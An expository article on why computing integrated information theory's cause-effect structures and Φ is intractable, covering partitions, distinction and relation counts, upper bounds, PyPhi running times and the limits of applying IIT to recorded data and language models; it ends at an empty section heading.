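# The computational intractability of unfolding cause-effect structures in integrated information theory

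## What has to be computed to unfold a cause-effect structure?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his colleagues have been developing since the early 2000s. It starts from five properties that they argue every experience has: it exists for whoever has it, is this particular experience, is a single whole, has definite borders and has a structure. They then ask what a physical system would need in order to have a counterpart to each property, and they answer entirely in terms of cause and effect. According to the theory, an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects among the parts of a system. Whether a brain or a chip is conscious, how much, and of what, depends on whether it has such a structure, and which one.

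Behaviour alone does not determine a system's cause-effect structure. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which sets out the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) describe three small devices that each count eight coins and then open a gate. The devices also step through their eight internal states in matching order. Only the wiring among their three units differs, but one device has a rich structure, another has a poor one, and the third splits into three separate systems. Finding the structure therefore requires a calculation on the wiring. This calculation is a tool for researchers, and *Integrated information theory* (2026) cautions that IIT does not imply that consciousness is itself an algorithm.

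### The starting table

Unfolding a cause-effect structure starts from a causal model with a finite number of units, which are its smallest elements. In the simplest case, each unit is either ON or OFF. The model's *transition probability matrix* (TPM) gives, for each state the units could be in, the probability of each state they could be in one time step later. For three ON/OFF units, the TPM has eight rows and eight columns.

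These probabilities come from intervention. The experimenter forces the system into a state, records what follows, and does the same for all the other states, including ones that the system would never reach by itself. The theory also assumes that, given the present state of the whole system, each unit updates independently of the others:

p(next state | current state) = p(next state of unit 1 | current state) × … × p(next state of unit n | current state)

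Two units may still behave the same way because they receive the same input. The assumption rules out any correlation that their inputs don't explain, as would arise if both units followed one hidden coin toss within the step. The calculation later relies on this to randomize the inputs to one unit without changing the inputs to the others.

The paper's running example has three units, A, B and C. Each adds up its weighted inputs and turns ON with a probability that rises with the sum along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Uppercase letters stand for ON and lowercase for OFF, so in state aBC, A is OFF while B and C are ON. Any result holds for one state only, and it also depends on what the units could have done. Albantakis and colleagues switch one unit OFF in a five-unit network, which changes the network's cause-effect structure somewhat. If they instead fix the unit so that it can only be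 OFF, the conscious system shrinks to four units, even though every unit is in the same state in both cases.

### Finding the complex

Any set of units in the model is a *candidate system*. Three units form seven candidates: a, B, C, aB, aC, BC and aBC. Each candidate gets a score, its *system integrated information* or φ_s, and the scores are then compared.

For aB, unit C is outside the system and counts as background. The effect side is easy to calculate because C's present state is known. The cause side depends on C's state one step earlier, which is unknown, so the calculation averages over C's possible earlier states, weighted by how well each explains the present. The result is two smaller TPMs for aB alone, one for effects and one for causes.

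Next comes the state that aB picks out as its effect. For each possible next state e, compute the *intrinsic information*

ii_e(s, e) = p(e | s) · log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Here s is the current state of the candidate, p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e, and p(e) is the average probability of e over all the states the candidate could be in now, each counted equally. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of e above chance. The factor in front of it lowers the score when the system's probability is spread over many next states. The resulting unit is called an ibit, for "intrinsic bit", because the weighting stops it from adding up the way ordinary bits do. The effect state is the e with the highest score. A similar search over the previous states finds the cause state, c. There the logarithm measures how far c raises the probability of s above chance, and the factor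 in front is the probability that c came before s, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that all earlier states were equally likely.

Now for the cutting. A *partition* θ divides the candidate into two or more parts and replaces the inputs of each part, its outputs, or both, with noise. Noise means an even average over all the states that the severed inputs could have had. The system aB can come apart in only one way, a from B, but there are three cuts to try: the link from B to a, the link from a to B, or both links. Each cut has a cost on the effect side:

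φ_e(s, θ) = p(e | s) · log₂ [ p(e | s) / p_θ(e | s) ]

In this formula e is the effect state already found, and p_θ(e | s) is its probability after the cut. If the cut changes nothing, the ratio is 1 and φ_e is zero; if the cut makes e more likely, φ_e is also set at zero. The cause side has a matching quantity,

φ_c(s, θ) = p(c | s) · log₂ [ p(s | c) / p_θ(s | c) ]

and the smaller of the two is the φ_s of the candidate for that partition. The reason for taking the smaller is that a system has to be a whole both in how it affects itself and in how it is affected.

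The *minimum partition* is the one that makes the least difference relative to the most it could have made. Finding it requires dividing each partition's value by the number of unit-to-unit connections the partition could sever. Otherwise, the search would tend to pick partitions that separate single units, because few connections run to a single unit, and would miss a real boundary between two large halves. The minimum partition's value before this division is the candidate's φ_s. If influence cannot travel from every unit to every other, some one-way cut makes no difference and φ_s is zero. A purely feed-forward network therefore has a φ_s of zero, whatever it can do.

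The remaining step is to compare the candidates' φ_s values. In the example, aB scores 0.17 ibits, a alone scores 0.04, and the full set aBC scores 0.13. Every other candidate that shares a unit with aB also scores below 0.17. That makes aB a *complex*, which is a candidate whose φ_s is higher than that of every candidate overlapping it. Only complexes count as subjects in IIT. The set aBC is also integrated, but the theory excludes it outright rather than assigning it a lesser share of consciousness. The search then sets a and B aside and repeats on the remaining units, here just C. Whether aB is a complex therefore depends on the candidates that overlap it, and can't be established by studying aB alone.

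The exact figures depend on conventions, such as how background units are treated. The 2022 preprint of the same title by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues also fixed C at its present state on the cause side, and the value for a was 0.06 instead of 0.04. In both versions aB had the highest value, but the published paper still lists the treatment of background units as an open choice.

### Distinctions

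So far the calculation has identified a subject but not what its experience is like. To determine that, it must find the causes and effects of mechanisms within the complex. Any subset of the complex's units, in its current state, is a *mechanism* to test, so aB has three: a, B and aB itself. The calculation considers each mechanism apart from the other units and finds its cause and effect within the complex. A *purview* is the set of units over which a mechanism has its cause or its effect. It can be any subset of the complex, and a mechanism's cause purview can differ from its effect purview.

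For a mechanism m and one possible effect purview Z, we first average over the units of the complex that are not in m, which removes their influence. We then compute the probability of each purview unit's state separately and multiply the results to get π(z | m), the probability that m leads to the purview state z. As before, we keep the state with the most intrinsic information.

Then test whether m really acts as one. A partition at this level splits the mechanism and the purview into pieces, joins each piece of the purview to at most one piece of the mechanism, and cuts all the other connections. A mechanism of one unit has no pieces, so the only test is to cut it off from its purview altogether. The mechanism aB gives more to try. One partition lets a alone account for one purview unit and B alone for the other. If the two of them, working apart, make the purview state as probable as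 aB does, then aB adds nothing and scores zero. The formula has the familiar shape:

φ_e(m, Z, θ) = π(z | m) · log₂ [ π(z | m) / π_θ(z | m) ]

For the purview Z, the value that counts is the one across the minimum partition, θ′, chosen by the same relative standard as for whole systems. The calculation then repeats all of this for every other purview and keeps the largest result:

φ_e(m) = max over all purviews Z of φ_e(m, Z, θ′)

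This is a search for the weakest cut inside a search for the strongest purview. Neither search can stop early on the strength of a promising value: a purview that survives ten cuts may fail the eleventh, and the next purview may beat it anyway. The cause side needs its own pair of searches, which end in φ_c(m), and the weaker side sets the score of the mechanism:

φ_d(m) = min [ φ_c(m), φ_e(m) ]

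If φ_d is above zero, the mechanism together with its cause and effect is a candidate *distinction*. The complex as a whole already specifies one cause state and one effect state. The procedure discards any candidate whose cause or effect conflicts with these states, such as by having a unit ON where the complex has it OFF, however high its φ_d.

In the two-unit example, all three mechanisms (a, B and aB) have a φ_d above zero. The positive value for aB shows that the pair has a cause and an effect of its own, beyond those of a and of B.

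### Relations and the final sum

The distinctions of a and aB each have a cause and an effect, which makes four purviews, and all four include the second unit in the OFF state, b. (The unit is currently ON, but causes concern the previous step and effects the next one.) Because of this overlap, the two distinctions form a *relation*, which is a set of distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states. Each distinction can take part through its cause, its effect or both, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways for them to overlap, which the paper calls faces, and here all nine exist. A single distinction can also have a relation with itself if its cause and effect overlap.

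The value of a relation among a set D of distinctions is

φ_r(D) = min over each distinction d in D of [ n · φ_d / u_d ]

where n is the number of units in the overlap and u_d is the number of different units in the cause and effect of d taken together. (A unit that is ON in the cause and OFF in the effect counts twice.) In words: spread the φ_d of each distinction evenly over its units, see how much of it lies in the overlap, and let the weakest member set the value. In the relation between a and aB, the overlap is the one unit b. A distinction that concerned b alone would bring its whole φ_d to the relation, and one spread over two units would bring half.

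All the distinctions and relations of a complex make up its *Φ-structure*, which IIT identifies with an experience. The last step is addition:

Φ = sum of all φ_d + sum of all φ_r

Φ is the sum of terms that were each partitioned earlier, so this step needs no partition. PyPhi, the open-source Python package for these calculations, follows the same order. The example in its *Getting started* guide computes the candidate distinctions, filters out those that conflict with the system's state, and then looks for relations.

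Ties can disrupt this order. Symmetrical systems often have two states or two purviews with equal scores, and in the preprint's appendix Albantakis and colleagues resolve some of these ties by choosing the option that leads to the larger Φ. In such cases, a choice that arises early in the procedure can't be made until the last step.

### φ_s selects the subject, Φ measures its structure

φ_s and Φ have similar symbols but different roles, and a high value of one does not predict a high value of the other. Overlapping candidate systems are compared by φ_s alone. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* describes maximal φ_s as identifying the system that supports consciousness. Φ then gives the quantity of consciousness in that system.

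In a six-unit ring from Albantakis and colleagues, each unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. The ring reaches its most likely next state with probability 0.982⁶, about 0.897. The minimum partition splits the ring into two halves of three units and cuts both links between them. (Cutting only one link gives the same relative loss, but the tie goes to the partition with the larger absolute loss.) Noise lowers the probability for each of the two affected units from 0.982 to 0.5, a loss of log₂(0.982/0.5) = 0.974 per unit. So φ_s is 0.897 × 2 × 0.974, just under 1.75 ibits; the paper gives 1.74. This is ten times the value for aB. No subset of the ring is integrated, so the whole ring is a complex.

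Its structure is still sparse. Each unit has the unit behind it as its cause and the unit ahead as its effect, with a φ_d of 0.982 × 0.974 = 0.956. Larger groups of units add nothing to what their members do separately, so there are only six distinctions, whose φ_d sums to 5.74. Relations arise only between units two places apart, which share the unit between them, and only if both specify the same state for it. In the state the paper analyses, with A ON and the rest OFF, four of the six such pairs meet this condition. Each overlap covers one of the two units in a distinction's purviews, so each relation has a value of half of 0.956. The four relations add 1.91, which brings Φ to the published figure of 7.65 ibits.

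Another six-unit network in the same paper, in the same state, has varied and partly overlapping connections. It too is a single complex, with 27 of 63 possible distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations, and a Φ of 11,452. Two of the coin counters have the same φ_s, exactly 2 ibits, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64.

Older results need care because the meaning of Φ has changed. In IIT 3.0, the 2014 version, the search for the complex took the internal structure of each candidate into account, and Φ covered only the distinctions that the minimum partition affected. In IIT 4.0, the search comes first and ignores that structure. For example, in a slightly rewired version of the rich six-unit network, all six units together have a φ_s of 0.15, but four of them alone reach 0.27. The six-unit set is therefore excluded, regardless of the size of the structure it might have unfolded into.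 The grain, which is what counts as one unit and one time step, is also chosen by the highest φ_s.

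## How fast do the numbers of distinctions and relations grow?

The network of A, B and C has seven candidate systems. A fourth unit would make it 15, because each of the seven can be kept as it is or extended with the new unit, and the new unit can also stand alone. In general, a model of N units has 2^N − 1 candidates, which is 1,023 for ten units, just over a million for 20, and about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

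The TPM grows even faster, with 2^N rows and 2^N columns. But because the units update independently, it is enough to record each unit's probability of turning ON after each state. That takes N × 2^N numbers, or 10,240 instead of 1,048,576 for ten units. The searches that start from this table take far more computation than building it.

### Candidate systems and their partitions

A search that starts with a single unit, adds others one at a time, and stops when φ_s no longer rises would save work but can fail. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with eight units, five of which, A to E, form a loop of strong connections. The φ_s of A, AB, ABC and ABCD stays low because some cut always avoids the strong connections. Adding E closes the loop and φ_s jumps, but adding any of the other three units then lowers it. Marshall and colleagues therefore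 compute φ_s for all 255 candidates. They find three complexes: unit F alone with 0.49 ibits, the five-unit loop with 0.12, and the pair GH with 0.06.

Every candidate with more than one unit also needs its own search for the minimum partition. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) still uses IIT 4.0's three options for each part (cut its inputs, its outputs or both). A division into k parts therefore allows 3^k combinations of these options, but many of them sever the same connections. A connection between two parts survives only if the sending part has lost just its inputs and the receiving part just its outputs. If we count each set of severed connections once, a division into k parts allows 3^k − 2^(k+1) + 2 different cuts, which is 3 for two parts, 13 for three and 51 for four.

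Three units can be divided into two parts in three ways, each giving 3 cuts, and into three parts in one way, giving 13 cuts, so a three-unit candidate has 3 × 3 + 13 = 22 cuts. A four-unit candidate has 150, a six-unit candidate 7,896, an eight-unit candidate 510,313, and a ten-unit candidate about 40 million. All the candidates in the eight-unit network together have about 1.3 million cuts.

It isn't safe to skip cuts that sever more links. In two of the three four-unit networks that Marshall and colleagues analyse, the minimum partition severs the links between two pairs of units in both directions, although a one-way cut would sever only half as many. In the third network, where one unit has only weak links to the rest, the minimum is a one-way cut. A cut into many parts can also do the least damage relative to the maximum possible, if that maximum grows faster than the actual damage.

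### Mechanisms, purviews and their partitions

In the worst case, the complex contains all N units and has 2^N − 1 mechanisms, each with 2^N − 1 possible purviews for its cause and as many for its effect. That makes 2 × (2^N − 1)² pairings of a mechanism with a purview, which is 18 for two units, 450 for four and 130,050 for eight. Each added unit multiplies the number by about four.

Each pairing of a mechanism with a purview has its own set of possible cuts. A mechanism of one unit has only the complete cut. For the mechanism aB, each purview unit can keep its connection from a, keep its connection from B, or lose both. This gives 3 cuts for a purview of one unit, 9 for two and 27 for three. With larger mechanisms, two purview units may keep connections from the same piece of the mechanism or from two separate pieces, but not from pieces that partly overlap. A mechanism of three units has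 7 cuts with a purview of one unit, 31 with two and 121 with three. When the mechanism and purview have four units each, there are 2,085 cuts, and when they have eight each, there are about 2.5 billion.

### The ceiling on relations

Distinctions then combine into relations. Any set of distinctions may form one, even a set with a single member, so D distinctions allow at most 2^D − 1 relations, one for each non-empty set. If every mechanism yields a distinction, D is itself 2^N − 1, which gives the ceiling stated by Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*:

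largest possible number of relations = 2^(2^N − 1) − 1

The table compares this upper bound with the work needed to find the distinctions. For a complex of N units, the third column gives the number of different cuts for each pairing of a mechanism with a purview, summed over all pairings on both the cause and effect sides.

| Units (N) | Mechanisms | Cuts to try for distinctions | Possible relations |
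|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 42 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 890 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 21,450 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | 609,722 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | about 21 million | about 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 8 | 255 | about 45 billion | about 5.8 × 10^76 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 1.9 × 10^14 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Up to four units, the number of cuts is similar to or larger than the number of relations. Beyond that, the relations increasingly outnumber the cuts. A computer that listed a billion relations per second would need about two seconds for five units and about 290 years for six. Listing the faces of each relation as well would take even longer, because a relation among h distinctions can have up to 3^h faces. Four units already allow more than a billion faces in total.

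The number of mechanisms and purviews to search grows exponentially with N. With the partitions included, the work grows somewhat faster than any fixed exponential, because the number of ways to divide a set does, but it stays far below the values in the last column of the table. Only the list of relations can grow doubly exponentially, with an exponent that itself doubles with each added unit. Calculating Φ requires the search for distinctions but not this list, because a closed formula gives the sum over relations directly from the distinctions.

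### How large the sums can get

The number of connections also limits how much integrated information each component can have. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi derive this limit by replacing k of a unit's inputs with noise, which means averaging over the 2^k states those inputs could have had. One of these is their actual state, so the average can't fall below 1/2^k of the original probability, and the logarithm in the formula for φ can't exceed k. φ is therefore at most 1 ibit per severed connection.

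A mechanism M and a purview Z have |M||Z| possible connections between them, where the bars stand for the number of units. This gives the first bound:

φ(m, Z) ≤ |M||Z|

The same reasoning limits φ_s for a whole system of N units to N(N − 1) ibits, because a unit's connection to itself never crosses a partition. For the six-unit ring, this limit is 30 ibits, and the actual value is 1.74 ibits.

To bound the sum over all distinctions, give every mechanism the largest possible purview, all N units. Each unit belongs to 2^(N−1) mechanisms, so the sizes of all the mechanisms add up to N × 2^(N−1), and

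sum of all φ_d ≤ (N²/2) × 2^N

This bound is 8 ibits for two units, 128 for four and 8,192 for eight. If no two mechanisms may have the same purview, it drops to N(N + 1)/4 × 2^N, or 4,608 ibits for eight units. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi contrast these figures with Shannon information, the standard measure in communication theory. The state of eight ON/OFF units can carry at most eight bits of Shannon information. A system has only about N² connections, but they count toward integrated information again for each of the 2^N − 1 mechanisms.

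A relation's φ_r cannot exceed the smallest φ_d among its distinctions, and no φ_d can exceed N². Multiplying N² by the greatest possible number of relations therefore gives an upper bound on the sum of φ_r that grows on the order of N² × 2^(2^N).

### Why the parts and the whole can't both reach their maximum

No system of more than one unit can reach these sums. In a system of two AND gates, A and B, each gate turns ON only if both were ON one step earlier. If both are ON now, both will certainly be ON next. Replacing all four connections with noise lowers each gate's probability of turning ON to 1/4 and the pair's to 1/16, a loss of log₂ 16 = 4 ibits. Smaller cuts also lose exactly 1 ibit per connection, and the tie is resolved in favor of the complete cut, so AB has its maximum of |M||Z| = 4. But A alone only raises each gate's probability of turning ON from 1/4 to 1/2, as does B alone,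 and each has a φ_d of 0.5. The three distinctions therefore sum to 5 ibits, below the upper bound of 8.

If each gate instead copies its own last state, A and B each reach the maximum of 1 ibit over themselves, and AB falls to zero because its parts account for everything it does.

If a mechanism M reaches its maximum over a purview Z, no mechanism that contains M or is contained in it can reach its own maximum over a purview that shares a unit with Z. To reach its maximum, a mechanism must make the state of its purview certain and must need every one of its units to do so. If a smaller mechanism inside M already made the shared unit's state certain, the remaining units of M would add nothing, and cutting their connections to that unit would make no difference. The same argument rules out a larger mechanism that contains M, because M already makes the shared unit's state certain without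 the extra units.

Mechanisms of equal size also limit each other's φ if they share units. Suppose a system has three units, all ON, and every pair guarantees that both its members will stay ON. Unit A must then turn ON whenever A and B are ON, whatever the state of C, and whenever A and C are ON, whatever the state of B. At least three of the system's eight states therefore turn A ON, but the pair AB can reach its maximum only if just two do. Suppose only those three states turn A ON, and B and C follow the matching rule. The minimum partition for AB leaves each of its units with only its own past state as input. Each then turns ON with probability 3/4, so φ_e over the purview AB is 2 × log₂(4/3), or 0.83 ibits out of a possible 4. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that, for any mechanism size K between 1 and N, if all mechanisms of size K guarantee their own next state, none of them reaches the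 maximum of K². The shortfall grows with the system, because each mechanism overlaps with more mechanisms of its own size.

### What constructed systems achieve

The proof also gives a method for building transition tables. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi built one for every mechanism size K in systems of four to eight units and calculated the results with PyPhi. They compared these results with a tighter, numerical bound, which adds up the best score that mechanisms of each size reach in such a construction, as though one system could achieve all these scores at once.

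The sum of φ_d in the constructed systems came very close to this bound. In the larger systems, the sum was highest when the mechanisms that guaranteed their own state contained about half the units. There are more mechanisms of that size than of any other, but larger mechanisms each have a higher φ_d, so the best size can be slightly above half. In a 12-unit system, the best size is seven units. There are 792 mechanisms of seven units and 924 of six, but the higher φ_d of each seven-unit mechanism more than makes up for the difference.

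Both the numerical bound and the sums achieved grew roughly as 2^N, without the extra factor of N² in the general ceiling. From four units to eight, 2^N increases 16-fold and the general ceiling 64-fold, so the general ceiling becomes a poorer guide to what a system can reach as N grows. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also tried random transition tables, keeping the best result of 100 runs, and found that tables containing only zeros and ones generally gave higher sums than tables with other probabilities. They derived the numerical bound for systems in which each mechanism has itself as its purview, and they suggest that it may hold for every system but haven't proved it. A system with a high sum in one state may have a low sum in another.

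For relations, the constructed systems again came close to the numerical bound, and their sums grew doubly exponentially. Small systems with real transition tables show this growth, so it is not just an artefact of a loose bound. The growth depends more on the size of the purviews than on the strength of the distinctions. If one more distinction includes a given unit in its cause or effect, the number of sets that can overlap on that unit roughly doubles, even if the new distinction is weak. The best case also requires distinctions with equally large purviews to have equal φ_d. Randomly wired systems can't meet that condition, but regular, grid-like ones are more likely to.

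### Possible and actual structures

Most of the networks described so far have far fewer distinctions and relations than the maximum possible. The six-unit ring has 63 mechanisms but only six distinctions. Those six distinctions allow 63 relations, but the ring has only four. Even the rich six-unit network has about one per cent of the 134 million relations that its 27 distinctions allow, because most sets of them have no overlap common to all their members.

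Sparse wiring, as in the ring, is one reason for such gaps, and the type of gate is another. In a network of exclusive-or gates, no single unit has an effect by itself, because a gate's output is equally likely to be on or off until all its inputs are fixed. Noise weakens the causes and effects that remain. When Marshall and colleagues made one unit in a four-unit network follow its rule only 60 per cent of the time, the whole system's intrinsic information fell from 4 ibits to 1.95. A unit that behaves like a fair coin regardless of its inputs has no cause within the system.

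Even a small cause-effect structure can require a large search. A mechanism fails to be a distinction only if, on its cause side or its effect side, every purview has a cut that makes no difference. Each of the ring's 57 failed mechanisms has 63 purviews per side, so a brute-force search has to find at least 57 × 63 = 3,591 such cuts to show that the ring has only six distinctions. The wiring diagram is enough to settle many of these cases, for example when no connection runs from a mechanism to a purview. The rest require calculation, and if the grain is also in question, the search has to cover the candidates at every other grain too.

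## How large are the systems that have been computed?

Researchers who compute with IIT mostly use PyPhi. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) presents the package as the theory's reference implementation, so its code also serves as a working statement of the definitions. The user supplies a transition probability matrix, a current state and, optionally, a list of the connections between units. PyPhi can return the whole structure or just one piece of it, such as the effect of a single mechanism. Mayner and colleagues note that computing single pieces is most useful for large systems, where the full calculation is infeasible. A published PyPhi result for a network may therefore cover much less than a complex with all its distinctions and relations.

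The worked example in the 2018 paper has three logic gates. Six of the seven mechanisms yield a distinction, all three gates together form the complex, and Φ is 1.92. The paper implements IIT 3.0, so this value isn't on the same scale as IIT 4.0 values, which are in ibits.

### Running times under IIT 3.0

Mayner and colleagues report that the running time for n units grows on the order of n·53^n, so each additional unit multiplies the time by a little more than 53. They put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units.

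On 32 processor cores, finding the main complex in rings of three, five and seven majority gates took about 1 second, 16 seconds and 2.75 hours, respectively. A majority gate turns ON when most of its inputs are ON, but these gates were noisy and sometimes broke that rule. Each gate exchanged signals with its two neighbours.

From five gates to seven, the time grew from 16 seconds to 9,900, or about 620-fold. That is about 25-fold per gate. If the same factor held for larger rings, the times would be:

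| Gates in the ring | Time on 32 cores | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 second | measured |
| 5 | 16 seconds | measured |
| 7 | 2.75 hours | measured |
| 8 | about 3 days | extrapolated |
| 9 | about 10 weeks | extrapolated |
| 10 | about 5 years | extrapolated |
| 12 | about 3,000 years | extrapolated |

The extrapolated rows rest on only two measurements and could well be too low. Between three and five gates, computing time grew by a factor of only about 4 per gate, so the factor was still rising. If it reached the rate in the formula, the ring of twelve would take more than 200,000 years. Even a thousand times as many cores would at best cut 3,000 years to three, and adding two gates would cancel most of that gain.

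The limit of 10 to 12 units can therefore hold only for favourable networks. Mayner and colleagues warn that actual times vary substantially, because a network's wiring determines how much work PyPhi can skip. But the ring is sparsely wired, with only two neighbours per gate, and it would still take years at ten gates. Each timing covers only one state. If every state of the seven-gate ring took as long, analysing all 128 would take about two weeks.

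Much of this computation comes from how IIT 3.0 defines Φ. To test whether a candidate is a whole, the calculation cuts the connections running one way between two parts, unfolds the cause-effect structure again from the altered TPM, and measures how far the new structure is from the old one. The full seven-unit ring allows 126 such cuts, and including the smaller candidates within it brings the total to as many as 1,932. Each cut requires a search through mechanisms and purviews.

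Checking which of the intact system's distinctions survive the cut would take much less computation, but it can give the wrong answer because a cut system sometimes has distinctions that the intact one lacks. An early version of PyPhi had a related mistake and was written on the assumption that the intact structure always had the larger sum of φ. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyphi*, version 0.7.1 corrected this after the developers found that a cut could increase the sum.

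Comparing probabilities also took a lot of computation. IIT 3.0 compares whole distributions over the states of a purview, usually with the *earth mover's distance*. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more work if they differ in more units. The general method takes time of order n·2^(3n) for a purview of n units, which is about 15 million for seven units and 10.7 billion for ten. Each partition tried needs a new comparison. PyPhi has a fast exact formula for effects, but causes still require the general method.

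### What IIT 4.0 changed

IIT 4.0 removed both of these sources of extra computation. A cut now requires new probabilities for only one effect state and one cause state, and the calculation unfolds a structure only after finding the complex. A six-unit network that forms a single complex now requires one structure in total, whereas under IIT 3.0 a six-unit network could require as many as 602 cut structures in addition to the intact ones.

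On the other hand, IIT 4.0 requires testing many more cuts: 7,896 for a six-unit candidate, compared with 62 in IIT 3.0. Each cut takes far less computation, but the number of cuts grows faster as units are added. IIT 4.0 also added relations, but calculating Φ doesn't require listing them.

The search for distinctions is still hard. In an informal test of the IIT 4.0 code on random networks, without parallel processing, the calculation took 5.8 seconds for four units, about two and a half minutes for five and 2 hours 13 minutes for six. Adding the fifth unit multiplied the time by 26, and adding the sixth multiplied it by 53. The test analysed only the full set of units, without searching smaller candidate systems. Its timings can't be compared directly with those from 2018, which used sparse rings and 32 cores, but they don't suggest that IIT 4.0 can be computed for much larger systems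 than IIT 3.0.

The software has lagged behind the theory. Albantakis and colleagues computed their 2023 examples with a development branch of PyPhi. In July 2026, PyPhi's repository page still described version 2.0, which implements IIT 4.0, as in development. The official release was still in the 1.x line, which implements IIT 3.0. Ecosyste.ms lists 1.2.0, from 2019, as the newest release.

PyPhi users can mistake which version of IIT they are running. The documentation's front page presents IIT 4.0 as the latest formalism, but its command for installing the stable release installs the IIT 3.0 code. Both versions output a number called Φ, and the 2.0 line of PyPhi can compute either one, depending on a setting. A Φ value therefore means little unless the paper reporting it names the version and the settings.

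### Networks in print

Most published calculations are for systems with well under ten units. The table lists some of the main ones by how much of the calculation they cover.

| Source | System | What they computed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | 2 to 4 units with 2 to 8 states each | Φ and distinctions of the full set (IIT 3.0) | 1,000 networks in each of ten classes |
| Mayner and colleagues | Ring of 7 majority gates | Main complex (IIT 3.0) | 2.75 hours |
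| Albantakis and colleagues | 3-unit coin counter | Full structure (IIT 4.0) | 6 distinctions, 60 relations, Φ = 21.01 |
| Albantakis and colleagues | 5-unit network | Full structure (IIT 4.0) | 23 distinctions, 13,740 relations, Φ = 22.26 |
| Albantakis and colleagues | 6-unit lattice | Full structure (IIT 4.0) | 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations, Φ = 11,452 |
| Marshall and colleagues | 8-unit network | φ_s of all 255 candidates | Three complexes |
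| Zaeemzadeh and Tononi | Constructed systems of 4 to 8 units | Sum of φ_d | Close to their numerical bound |

The largest systems in this table have eight units, and neither eight-unit entry is a search for the complex followed by a full list of its distinctions and relations. The richest full structure has six units. The literature also includes a 117-unit model of a computer, but it has roughly 1.7 × 10^35 candidate systems, too many to search exhaustively, so conclusions about it cannot rely on brute force alone.

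The number of relations is a poor guide to Φ. The five-unit network has 229 times as many relations as the coin counter, yet its Φ is only about 6 per cent higher. In the PyPhi documentation's worked example, the coin counter's 60 relations contribute 17.88 ibits, an average of about 0.3 each. In the five-unit network, the average can't exceed 0.002 ibits. The five-unit network also has a far smaller share of its possible relations, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the 8.4 million that its 23 distinctions allow, while the coin counter has 60 of a possible 63.

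In a five-unit network, fixing one unit in the OFF state lowers Φ from 22.26 to 3.35, although the other four units still have 14 of their 15 possible distinctions. Because one unit can matter this much, it is risky to extrapolate from a small network to a larger one that contains it. Albantakis and colleagues expect changes in a single unit to matter less in larger systems, but calculations on networks this small can test that expectation only to a limited extent.

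A system can also grow by having units with more than two states. Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*, extended PyPhi to handle such units and compared ten classes of random networks. Two units with eight states each have 64 joint states, as many as six ON/OFF units. But two units have only three mechanisms to test, while six have 63, so a system with a large TPM can have a very small cause-effect structure.

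Gomez and colleagues found that, other things being equal, average Φ was higher in networks with more units, and also in networks with more states per unit when the number of units was the same. The total number of joint states did not predict Φ reliably. They analysed each network in one randomly chosen state and did not search for complexes within it. A survey of this kind has to use small systems because 10,000 analyses at 2.75 hours each would take more than three years.

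They also analysed a model of a real biological mechanism, in which the tumour-suppressing protein p53 interacts with Mdm2, a protein that inhibits it. One of the model's three units represents p53 and has three levels. The other two represent Mdm2 in the nucleus and in the rest of the cell, and each is either ON or OFF. In the state they chose, all the distinctions came from single units.

Biologists often replace a three-level unit like this one with two ON/OFF units. Gomez and colleagues compared two methods for doing this. One produced a structure that again had only single-unit mechanisms, while the other added many mechanisms of several units and raised Φ. Neither reproduced the original's Φ and structure, although both methods are designed to preserve important features of the original model's behaviour. Even when a calculation is exact for a given model, its result can therefore depend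 heavily on how the system was simplified to make that model.

### Recorded data and language models

This dependence is more serious if the model comes from recordings, because PyPhi also accepts a TPM estimated from data. Mayner and colleagues caution against using such a TPM without checks. In observed time series, such as EEG recordings of brain activity, the next state may depend on more than the current one, and the units may not update independently.

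Language models have the same problem, and the gap in size is even larger. One layer of a large model holds thousands of activation values for each token, while an exact calculation can handle about a dozen units at most. Before applying PyPhi, researchers must reduce these values to a few variables, for instance by selecting some activations or averaging over groups. They must then divide each variable into a small number of states, such as ON and OFF, and count how often each joint state follows another. The resulting Φ is for this reduced system. With six ON/OFF variables, it covers at most 63 mechanisms, regardless of how many parameters the language model has.

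The choice of time step also matters. If a step is one layer, the calculation treats values stored in different layers as successive states of the same unit. If a step is one generated word, the calculation combines everything that happens between the layers into a single transition.

Recordings are also likely to leave gaps, because some joint states never occur. A standard conversion of the p53 model to four ON/OFF units has similar gaps, since it specifies what happens after only 12 of the 16 joint states. Each of the four missing rows in the transition table needs an ON or OFF value for four units, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to complete the table even if the system is free of noise. Gomez and colleagues point out that different completions can add different causal connections.

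Even complete data can suggest a connection that doesn't exist. Suppose that an unrecorded unit is set ON or OFF at random at every step, and that X copies it after one step and Y after two. X's state will then predict Y's next state perfectly, and a TPM estimated from recordings of X and Y will show an influence of X on Y, even though forcing X ON or OFF would not affect Y. The 2.0 line of PyPhi includes a tool that estimates a causal model from observed transitions and reports its uncertainty. This can help when a state occurs rarely, but more recordings of X and Y alone would make the false connection look more certain.

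Language models have an advantage over brains here, since researchers can overwrite activations directly and observe the effects. In a reduced system, though, many settings of the underlying activations correspond to the same ON or OFF value, and they may have different effects. The resulting TPM would also still describe variables in a program. IIT attributes consciousness to physical units, which for a language model would have to be parts of the chips that run it.

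## Is the problem itself hard, and which shortcuts stay exact?

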